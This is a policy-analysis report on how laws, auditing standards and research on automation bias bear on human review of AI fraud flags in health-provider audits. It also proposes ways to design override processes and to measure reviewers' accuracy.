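A health programme's own rules determine which audit decisions need a nurse, a coder or a senior official. General laws on AI and personal data also apply, and auditors follow the standards of their profession. Legislators designed most of these laws to protect individuals, such as people applying for benefits or loans, so they often give little protection to a company that bills a health programme.

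| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires of people | Does it cover a fraud flag on a health provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Developers and users of high-risk AI | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Probably not for a company; unclear for a doctor who bills in her own name |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | Organisations that process personal data | A real human role in serious decisions, with exceptions | Only for individuals, and only if the flag largely determines a serious decision |
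| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (since February 2026) | Organisations that process personal data | "Meaningful human involvement", or else extra safeguards | As for the GDPR |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (minimum practices due by April 2026) | Federal agencies | Trained operators, suitable oversight and human review on appeal | If it is a principal basis for a significant decision |
| Australia's AI policy, version 2.0 (since December 2025) | Australian government agencies | Staff training and governance of each use | Yes, if the tool counts as AI |
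| US Government Auditing Standards | Inspectors general, and auditors whose contract or governing law requires it | Professional judgement, competence and enough good evidence | They govern the finding that follows the flag |

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", which has nothing to do with health providers.) The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

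- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

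These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but are weaker on self-control and fitting intentions. Article 14 does not mention caseloads or pay, so an agency could argue that it complies even if its reviewers have two minutes per file and earn a bonus for recoveries. A court might hold that the duty of support includes giving reviewers enough time, but the bonus would be harder to challenge.

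### Does the high-risk list cover audits of health providers?

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The closest entry, point 5(a), covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that applicants typically depend on such benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

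The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks sickness benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a case handler. It considers the tool high-risk, even though a person decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because flagging an application can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

A flag can affect a home-care agency in the same ways, but the Commission places tools that assess companies' claims for reimbursement of costs outside point 5(a), because the claims do not come from natural persons. A European health fund that used software to flag a company like Tarn Lane for its growth would therefore probably not be using high-risk AI under this entry. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also places private health insurers' tools for checking claims outside the entry on health insurance.

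The examples do not settle whether point 5(a) covers a doctor who bills in her own name. She is a natural person, so the Commission's reason for excluding companies does not apply to her. But the Commission describes the benefits in point 5(a) as those people need to take part in society, and a doctor's fee for treating a patient is not such a benefit. The second argument seems stronger because it follows the purpose of point 5(a).

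The same software could be high-risk or not depending on its intended purpose, and it is more likely to be high-risk if it is meant to judge patients. Suppose the fund's software reads a therapist's notes and estimates whether a man with heart failure still qualifies for home care. If the fund used the estimate only to reclaim money from the agency, it could say that it was auditing a company. If it also used the estimate to stop the man's care, it would be evaluating his eligibility.

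A separate entry covers some law enforcement tools, including certain tools that profile people during criminal investigations. A fraud tool that police use could therefore be high-risk even if the health fund's own tool is not.

The Commission also exempts some tools that fall within point 5(a) but perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. One example is software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission assumes here that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By contrast, a chatbot that answers legal questions about an applicant's eligibility is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision.

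The exemption for summaries is too generous if handlers are short of time. A hurried handler may never open the reports, so a summary that omits the note about a patient's two days of exhaustion can change the outcome as much as bad legal advice can. Requiring handlers to read the reports would not prevent this unless their employers checked that they did.

The Commission published the guidelines as a draft for comment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that they are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national regulators to follow them.

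### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex. The stated reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies.

The duties will apply to a system already in use on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An authority that introduced an eligibility tool in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

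Organisations that use any kind of AI system, including a tool that flags health companies, must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". But the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. An agency could comply by offering its reviewers a suitable course, even if some of them still misunderstood the scores.

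### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. Only natural persons have this right, so a doctor with her own practice has it but a hospital company does not.

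A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the law could leave the applicant unprotected, since the lender would usually be unable to explain the score and the credit agency would not have to.

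The ruling concerned lending, but its reasoning could extend to audits. Suppose a vendor scores doctors for a health fund, and the fund suspends payments to 97 of the 100 doctors with the highest scores. If the fund's officials looked at little besides the score, the score itself could count as the decision. But if they interviewed patients and read the records in every case, the 97 suspensions might show only that the score was accurate. A court would need to know what the officials considered as well as how often they agreed with the score.

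Article 22 is less likely to cover a flag that leads only to a request for records. Answering the request may take the doctor a day, but the request does not determine whether she is paid.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act permits fully automated decisions in more cases than the old law did, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health information. An organisation that makes a fully automated decision must inform the person about it and allow them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

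The word "meaningful" should exclude an official who approves a list of suspensions without reading it. The Act does not specify how much time, skill or information an official needs, but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. An official who studied a file carefully but misunderstood it would probably still count as meaningfully involved.

### The American memorandum

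The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such AI. They must test it before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a timely human review and an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in some circumstances.

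CMS could hardly deny that suspending payments materially affects a provider, but it could dispute that software was a principal basis for the decision. If a flag led an investigator to interview 30 patients, and 20 said they had never met the nurse, the interviews would be the principal basis. But if an official suspended the top 200 providers on a ranked list after a short discussion, the principal basis would be the software's ranking.

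An agency therefore has a reason to describe its software as one factor among many. The memorandum would work better if agencies recorded what the official knew before and after seeing the score, because that record would be harder to tailor after a complaint. The memorandum does not bind state Medicaid agencies, which also use software to choose providers for audit.

### Australia's policy and the meaning of "AI"

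Version 2.0 of Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* covers any use of AI that meets at least one of several tests, according to the ANAO. One test is whether the AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect individuals, communities or organisations. Another is whether its designers intended it to use personal or sensitive data. A machine-learning model that ranks doctors by their risk of fraud would meet the second of these tests and probably the first.

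Agencies had to adopt a strategy for AI by 15 June 2026. They have until 15 December 2026 to introduce training and governance arrangements for individual uses, so some of the most relevant requirements are not yet due. The policy is not legislation. A Senate committee recommended a law on high-risk AI in November 2024, but the ANAO's April 2026 summary of the government's response mentions no such law.

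The policy applies only to AI, so when the health department replaced machine learning with standard statistics in December 2025, its fraud models no longer fell under the policy, at least by the department's own classification. The ANAO says the department will have to fix the gaps in the system's development and checking if it uses an AI-enabled model there again. Until then, the statistical models can flag the same doctors without triggering those requirements.

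That classification is debatable. The Australian government defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A logistic regression fitted to past claims arguably meets that definition. In any case, a wrongly flagged doctor faces the same inquiry whichever method the department used, so a rule based on the flag's effect would protect her better than one based on the technique.

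### What auditing standards require

Auditing standards regulate the conclusion more directly. GAO issues the US Government Auditing Standards, often called the Yellow Book. Federal inspectors general must follow them, and so must other auditors if a law, contract or grant requires it. They do not automatically bind a private contractor that reviews Medicare claims under CMS's manual.

The Yellow Book requires auditors to use professional judgement when they plan an audit, carry it out and report the results. The team must collectively have the competence for the work. It must also support its findings with "sufficient, appropriate evidence", meaning enough evidence that is relevant, valid and reliable.

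In its 2021 AI accountability framework, GAO asks agencies to define procedures for human supervision. In April 2025 it told Congress that good data and a skilled workforce were essential if AI was to help reduce fraud and improper payments. This is advice rather than law, but GAO rightly treats the reviewer's skill as part of what makes the tool work.

Standards for auditing company accounts cover technology in more detail. *Auditor's Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing* (Tashkovski and Zdolšek, 2026) reviews several of them. Under ISA 315, an international standard on assessing risks, the auditor remains responsible for evaluating evidence and exercising judgement even when using automated tools.

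The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, amended two of its standards in June 2024. The changes apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Tashkovski and Zdolšek describe three main requirements:

| The auditor must | What this would mean in a claims audit |
|---|---|
| Evaluate whether electronic information is reliable | Check that the billing data are complete before trusting an outlier statistic |
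| Achieve each purpose separately when one procedure serves several | Not treat the analysis that selected a provider as proof that it overbilled |
| Determine whether items picked out by technology reveal misstatements or weak controls | Follow up each flagged claim, and consider whether the flags together show a wider problem |

These rules do not bind health programmes, and the right-hand column is only an analogy. But the second requirement would have prevented several of the disputes that audited providers described, in which a ZPIC used a growth rate or an average length of stay first as the reason for the audit and then as the accusation.

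### Why a model score alone is weak evidence

A Yellow Book finding usually sets out the rule that applied, what happened, the cause and the effect. In the Tarn Lane case, the rule was that the patient must be homebound, and the therapist's notes showed what he could do. The cause might have been a careless assessment, and the effect was a $2,000 overpayment. The growth flag provided none of these elements and did not show which of the agency's 1,200 claims was wrong.

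A fraud score has the same weakness even when it is accurate on average, because it measures how closely a provider resembles others. The provider may not be able to rebut the score, and an auditor may not be able to reproduce it if the vendor has since changed the model. An auditor who relied on it would also struggle to explain to a judge why this provider owed money when an honest one with the same score did not.

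A score can still contribute to a case. Its weight depends on how much more often non-compliant providers receive a high score than compliant ones do:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of non-compliant providers with this evidence ÷ share of compliant providers with it)

In the invented programme of 100,000 providers, the odds before any evidence were 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 16 (80 per cent ÷ 5 per cent) to give 16 to 99, which is a probability of 14 per cent, as in the earlier calculation.

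Suppose an investigator then telephones a flagged provider's patients and several deny receiving any visits. If such denials occur with 60 per cent of non-compliant providers and 2 per cent of compliant ones, whether or not the tool has flagged them, they multiply the odds of non-compliance by another 30, raising the probability to about 83 per cent. The auditor would still have to establish which visits did not take place, but she would now have good grounds for a full investigation.

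A second model might add no new evidence. If it used the same billing data and flagged 90 per cent of the providers that the first model had flagged, at the same rate for compliant and non-compliant providers, the second flag would not change the odds that a provider was non-compliant. A file with two high scores could still look much stronger than a file with one.

Computer output is much better evidence when it reports a fact rather than a probability. If the data are reliable, a list showing that a laboratory submitted the same claim number twice can be strong evidence of a duplicate, and an auditor can check it against the original claims. She cannot check a single provider's probability score in this way, because a provider with a 90 per cent score may be honest even if the score was calculated correctly.

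The evidence an agency needs also depends on what it wants to do. A score is enough to justify requesting a few records, but CMS's manual also requires analysis of the facts for a payment suspension. A finding that a provider owes money requires evidence about the payments themselves.

### Presence without accuracy

A person can satisfy most of these rules and still be wrong. Many of Michigan's investigators probably had the authority to disagree with the computer, yet the state later reversed a large share of their fraud findings. Requiring human involvement would not have revealed that they were applying a bad rule about wages.

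The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state that level in the instructions. The Act sets no comparable requirement for the decisions that affect people, which the system and its overseer produce together.

Publishing an AI tool's accuracy could make oversight worse. Tashkovski and Zdolšek describe a 2026 study by Dierckx and colleagues in which auditors could tell good AI recommendations from bad ones, but relied more on the bad ones when the AI's reported accuracy was high. A nurse who reads that a tool is 95 per cent accurate may therefore be less likely to reject an answer that looks wrong to her.

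Article 14 demands more oversight for one kind of AI, remote biometric identification systems such as live facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4 per cent. The benefit would disappear if both made the same mistakes, as two nurses might if they had learned the same faulty rule about dated signatures.

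Auditing standards come closer to requiring a correct result, because a finding that lacks evidence does not meet them even if an auditor has signed it. Audit organisations that follow the Yellow Book must also have an outside peer review, generally every three years. Reviewers examine a selection of audits and the organisation's quality controls, so they may discover that staff have been copying a tool's conclusions. But they check compliance with the standards and do not normally calculate how often the findings were wrong.

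Legislators have good reasons to regulate the process instead of the result. They cannot specify the correct answer for every patient who might be homebound, and a fixed limit on errors would tempt agencies to audit only the easiest cases. But a law could require an agency to measure its reviewers' errors without setting a limit on them. The American memorandum partly does this by requiring agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, but an agency might test only the software and not the nurse who uses it.

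## How should review and override be designed and tested?

An agency can measure its reviewers' errors only if it records what each reviewer concluded, why, and whether the tool changed her mind. The process below would produce that record. Researchers have tested some of its steps on doctors, students and volunteers, but none of the trials involved people who audit health claims.

| Step | What happens | State of the evidence |
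|---|---|---|
| First look | The reviewer receives a question, the payment rule and the full file, but no score | In live use for a British benefit; effect on staff not reported |
| Provisional judgement | She records "proper", "improper" or "undetermined" | Tested in other kinds of work, with mixed results |
| Explanation | The tool shows its reason and where to check it | Tested; helps when checking is easy |
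| Outside evidence | She consults something the tool did not use | Recommended only |
| Decision | She upholds or clears the flag, with reasons either way | Written reasons tested on students |
| Second reviewer | A colleague independently judges doubtful or costly cases | Simulated with data from earlier experiments |
| Suspension of the tool | A named official switches off a faulty rule or model | Recommended only |

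### Judging the file before seeing the score

A sixty-page file is hard to read without knowing what to look for, so the reviewer should start with a question, such as whether the patient was homebound from 3 March to 1 April. She can answer it without seeing a risk score. But if the tool selects every file she reviews, she knows that it has flagged them all as suspicious.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to pick out risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive these requests mixed with randomly chosen ones. They see no risk rating, do not know that a model referred the case, and make every decision themselves. DWP describes the mixture as a safeguard against human bias but does not report what staff would have decided if they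 had seen the score. A health programme could do the same by adding 100 random claims to every 900 flagged ones, though 100 providers would then have to produce records for claims that had raised no suspicion.

Asking people for a judgement before showing them the advice is a form of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts them before they can accept an answer automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also reviews a study of 373 people in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

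AI advice can sway experts even after they have formed a view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.51), and the effect was stronger under time pressure. A provisional judgement is still worth recording because it makes such shifts visible. If a nurse enters "proper" and changes it to "improper" after seeing the flag, a supervisor can ask which page led her to change it.

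A simpler method is to delay the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this with written medical cases. Participants answered and moved on before seeing the recommendation in 103 of the 306 decisions where it was correct and 31 of the 102 where it was wrong. The delay kept about a third of decisions independent, but people missed good advice at about the same rate as bad advice. An audit office should therefore require reviewers to look at the flag eventually, even if they feel sure of their answer.

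Reviewers also need to be able to enter "undetermined". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced how often people suspended judgement by about 16 percentage points and reduced their accuracy by about 18 points. Raising the stakes did not significantly change either effect. A nurse who has to choose between "proper" and "improper" for a file with two missing pages may adopt the tool's answer when she should request the pages.

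Provisional judgements take time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports that when university staff and students planned how to oversee an AI that graded tests, most of them started by grading every test themselves, and so lost much of the time the AI was meant to save. A nurse who judges every file before seeing the tool's output will also save little time. An office could require provisional judgements only for expensive cases and a random tenth of the others, which would still show how much the tool influences reviewers.

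### Explanations that a reviewer can check

*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A flag for a duplicate bill meets this condition if it shows the two claim numbers, but a flag whose only explanation is that a provider "resembles past offenders" does not.

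A useful explanation would state a fact and where to check it in the record. If a language model flags a doctor's order as missing, it should list the pages it searched and any it could not read. The reviewer could then go straight to, for example, an illegible fax on page 41.

Another option is to warn the reviewer when a particular answer looks unreliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI each judged six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6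 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The case-by-case rating is more likely to have helped, since other research suggests that a high overall accuracy figure can make auditors trust bad advice. But the rating can fail if several models misread the same page in the same way and give a wrong answer a green light.

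### Evidence that the tool did not have

A reviewer should have to consult at least one source the tool did not use before upholding a flag. For a flag based on billing data, the patient's file would be enough. If a language model has already read the file, the reviewer needs something else, such as a call to the patient or the provider's explanation. Nobody has tested this requirement in a trial, but the Medicare and Michigan cases support it, because in both a single call could have cleared up some of the accusations.

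The rule needs an exception for fraud investigations where a call would warn a dishonest provider. The investigator could then use a source the provider does not control, such as a pharmacy's records or the nurse's appointments with other patients. The investigator should record why she did not ask the provider.

### Reasons for upholding as well as clearing

Many organisations ask for an explanation only when someone departs from the tool. At the accounting firms that Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied through 14 interviews, AI tools were generally optional, but managers had to explain why they were not using them. The firms sensibly treated these explanations as feedback for improving the tools, but the requirement still favours using them.

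In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a rule that requires people to give reasons for accepting as well as rejecting AI suggestions. Each of 129 students at an American university wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a reason for every decision.

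| | Decision only | Decision with written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Students who accepted all eight | 20 of 65 | 10 of 64 |
| Median time taken by the other students | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

Students who had to give reasons became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, and did not simply reject more suggestions. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, but this rise was not statistically significant. Many of their reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "it's reasonable", and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Professional reviewers might do better because they know the subject, or worse because they would have to write reasons all day for years.

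To discourage stock phrases, an audit office could require reviewers to name a page, a fact and the applicable rule in each reason they give. "Therapist's note, page 23: patient needed two days to recover from a short walk" takes little longer to write than "records reviewed, flag not supported", and a colleague can check it. Tao and colleagues did not test this format.

Reasons also help to protect the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure output. An override should count as justified if the evidence the reviewer had at the time supported it, even if the payment later proves improper. Managers should also leave override rates out of performance reviews and allow for the extra time a careful override takes. These protections are still only recommendations, and should not cover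 someone who repeatedly clears files without opening them.

### Who may override, and when a second person decides

The reviewer who has read the file should be able to clear an ordinary flag without a supervisor's approval. A supervisor should be able to reopen a decision to clear or uphold a flag, but only with a written reason.

Second reviewers are expensive, so an agency needs a rule for when to use them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined one in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. The paper compared this rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It simulated the rule by pairing people who had worked without AI, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such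 as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting false headlines.

The rule gave correct answers 4.45 percentage points more often. When the AI was right, people who disagreed with its advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent second person reached the AI's answer 71 per cent of the time. The rule did worse when the AI was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice and disagreed with it kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time.

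The rule's value therefore depends on how often the AI is right, which was 77 per cent of the time in these datasets. The rule gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so on these averages it would stop helping if the AI were right less than about 53 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of a tool's flags were right, the rule would gain about 1.5 points. If only 14 per cent were right, as in the invented programme with 100,000 providers, it would lose almost 9. These estimates are rough because the averages come from other tasks, but they suggest that the rule is better suited to an accurate language model that reads whole files than to a statistical flag.

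The simulation needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to the most skilled staff, since they would see only a minority of the cases.

For statistical flags, it would be better to choose cases for a second review by their consequences. A second clinician, who has not been told the first reviewer's answer, should read any file that will be used in an extrapolation and any file that the first reviewer marked "undetermined". This is again a recommendation, but a few more hours of a nurse's time would cost far less than the $48,000 that Tarn Lane lost through one decision.

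### Who may switch off the tool

It is better to stop a recurring mistake than to keep overriding it. In *Compliant and Effective AI Integration in Middle Revenue Cycle Functions*, Beaudoin and Koors recommend that hospitals using AI to code their bills set up alerts for falling accuracy and write criteria for returning to manual coding. They also want hospitals to recode random samples by hand, weekly during a pilot and monthly afterwards, and suggest a target of at least 95 per cent exact matches. Beaudoin and Koors are consultants and cite no trial of these recommendations, but an audit agency could adopt most of them unchanged.

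Any reviewer should be able to report a suspected fault, and a named official outside the team that built the tool should have the power to suspend the tool. Suspending one rule is usually enough. For example, if second readers confirmed 20 overrides of the missing-date rule in a week, the official could switch off that rule while the search for duplicate bills continued. The agency would also have to hold back existing findings based on the faulty rule.

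### Training with wrong answers

People with general training in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning, while those who received advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

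Professional experience may reduce the effect of incorrect AI feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect feedback on medical images reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians to make their own assessment first, look for contradictions and practise on deliberately wrong AI advice. For claim reviewers, a practice file might contain a signed order that the tool reports as missing. Some files should contain correct flags too, or trainees may learn to distrust every flag. An office could test the training by giving it to half of its reviewers first and comparing the two halves on the same files.

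### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 flags, 400 of them wrong, and two teams review the same flags and override 200 each. Their override rates are the same, but one team may have overridden more correct flags than the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four measures that separate good overrides from bad ones.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective overrides (wrong flags cleared) | 150 | 70 |
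| Detrimental overrides (correct flags cleared) | 50 | 130 |
| Detrimental adherence (wrong flags upheld) | 250 | 330 |
| Correct adherence (correct flags upheld) | 550 | 470 |
| Total errors | 300 | 460 |

Without review, there would be 400 errors. Both teams override 20 per cent of flags, but Team A reduces the errors to 300 and Team B raises them to 460. Team B would have done slightly better by choosing its 200 overrides at random, because about 80 would have been right, leaving 440 errors.

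The office should therefore track both how often reviewers correct wrong flags and how often they wrongly clear correct ones. Team A corrects 37.5 per cent of wrong flags and wrongly clears 8.3 per cent of correct ones. Team B corrects 17.5 per cent of wrong flags and wrongly clears 21.7 per cent of correct ones. A manager who saw only the first rate might urge Team B to override more flags, when the team needs to learn which flags to override.

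Total errors can also mislead if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Overriding does more good than harm if:

Share of overrides that are right > cost of a wrong clearance ÷ (cost of a wrong clearance + cost of a wrong finding)

Suppose a wrong finding costs an honest provider $5,000, while wrongly clearing a flag costs the programme $2,000. Overrides then save more than they cost if over 2 ÷ 7, or 29 per cent, of them are right. Team B passes this threshold, since 35 per cent of its overrides are right. Its 70 corrections save $350,000 and its 130 mistakes cost $260,000. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 71 per cent and Team A, at 75 per cent, would only just pass. An agency should settle these values before it compares teams, because it could otherwise choose values that make its results look better.

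### Finding out which overrides were right

In practice the office does not know which 400 flags are wrong. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors and correct them accurately. A checklist could confirm that both teams have an override button and have used it, but not whether one team detects and corrects errors better than the other. The experiments require staff who know how to design them.

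The most direct test is a blind second reading, in which an experienced reviewer judges a random sample of files without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include upheld flags as well as overrides. Suppose the office rereads 100 of Team A's 200 overrides and 100 of its 800 upheld flags. If the second readers disagree with 25 of the overrides and 31 of the upheld flags, the office can estimate that Team A made 50 wrong overrides and upheld about 248 wrong flags. Given sampling error, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 180 to 325.

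CMS once ran a partial version of this check. An independent contractor with clinicians and policy experts reviewed a monthly random sample of the recovery auditors' findings, and in 2012 the auditors scored 92 per cent or higher, according to HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy*. But the sample contained only claims on which an auditor had found an improper payment, so the reviewers knew the auditor's conclusion and could not find overpayments the auditor had missed.

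Planted cases test whether reviewers notice errors that the audit office already knows about. Airports similarly add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners spot them. An audit office could take closed files with well-established correct answers, remove the names, flag some wrongly and others correctly, and mix them with live work. It would have to make sure that no provider received a letter as a result.

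Reviewers need to be tested with both correct and incorrect flags, because if all the planted flags were wrong, a reviewer who cleared everything would get a perfect score. In the art-judging experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51 to 34 per cent. Participants who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct, which suggests that some were simply ignoring it.

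Planted cases are better for testing a team than for judging one person. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be between 39 and 78 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport screening, recommends pooling results over many images and using a large, representative library of threats. In claims work, a representative library would include cases where it is debatable whether the patient is homebound, as well as obvious forgeries.

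None of these tests shows what the tool missed, so the office also has to audit some unflagged claims at random. If 7 per cent of payments are improper, 300 random claims should turn up about 21, but random audits work badly for rare errors. In the invented programme, the tool missed 200 seriously non-compliant providers among the 94,250 it did not flag, so the office would have to investigate about 470 providers to find one. Tip-offs are a cheaper way to learn about rare frauds.

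Random cases also provide a baseline for judging the flags. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. But if random selection finds few cases, the model may still find few. Its correct flags led to about 2,300 rejections a year, less than 0.2 per cent of applications, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. A researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, questioned whether the tool was proportionate.

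### Results by type and size of provider

Good overall results can hide poor ones for small agencies or rural doctors. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis of fraud detection at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found differences related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. In a later analysis, for 2024–25, DWP compared how often the model flagged each group with how often staff confirmed the flags. The model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed a smaller share of those flags. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for these groups and decided to retrain it.

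A health programme could make the same comparison between groups of providers. Suppose its tool flags 6 per cent of small home-care agencies and 3 per cent of large ones, and reviewers confirm 30 per cent of the flags on small agencies and 60 per cent of those on large ones. The ratio of small to large agencies is 2.0 for the flag rate and 0.5 for the confirmation rate, both well outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 beyond which DWP treats a ratio as notable.

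This comparison is flawed because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever an employee refuses the payment. If employees were too strict with one group, the model would appear accurate for that group. Blind second readings, broken down by type and size of provider, would show whether the errors came from the model or the staff.

### From an override record to a correction

The invented record below concerns a home-care claim. Its entries would be the same for a flag that the reviewer upheld.

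| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Number 0417, small home-care agency, $2,000 |
| Question | Did a doctor sign and date the order for care? |
| Provisional judgement | Proper |
| Tool's output, shown afterwards | Order undated (rule 12, version 3) |
| Final decision | Flag cleared |
| Reason | The signature software printed the date beside the doctor's name (page 41), which the policy accepts |
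| Evidence the tool did not use | The agency's log of electronic signatures |
| Suspected cause | The rule recognises only handwritten dates |
| Blind second reading | Proper |
| Outcome | Rule corrected; 60 earlier refusals reopened |

An override record might reflect just one unusual file. The office can find the cause of overrides more reliably by grouping the records by rule, reason and reviewer.

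| Pattern in the records | Likely fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Several reviewers clear flags from one rule for the same reason, and second readers agree | The rule does not match the policy | Change the rule and reopen payments it refused |
| The flagged facts are true but often innocent, such as rapid growth at new agencies | The model lacks information | Add the opening date, retrain the model and run both versions on the same claims |
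| Second readers reject one reviewer's overrides far more often than her colleagues' | She misunderstands the policy or distrusts the tool | Go through the files with her and test her again |
| Second readers disagree with one another | The policy or guideline is vague | Clarify it before blaming the tool or the reviewer |

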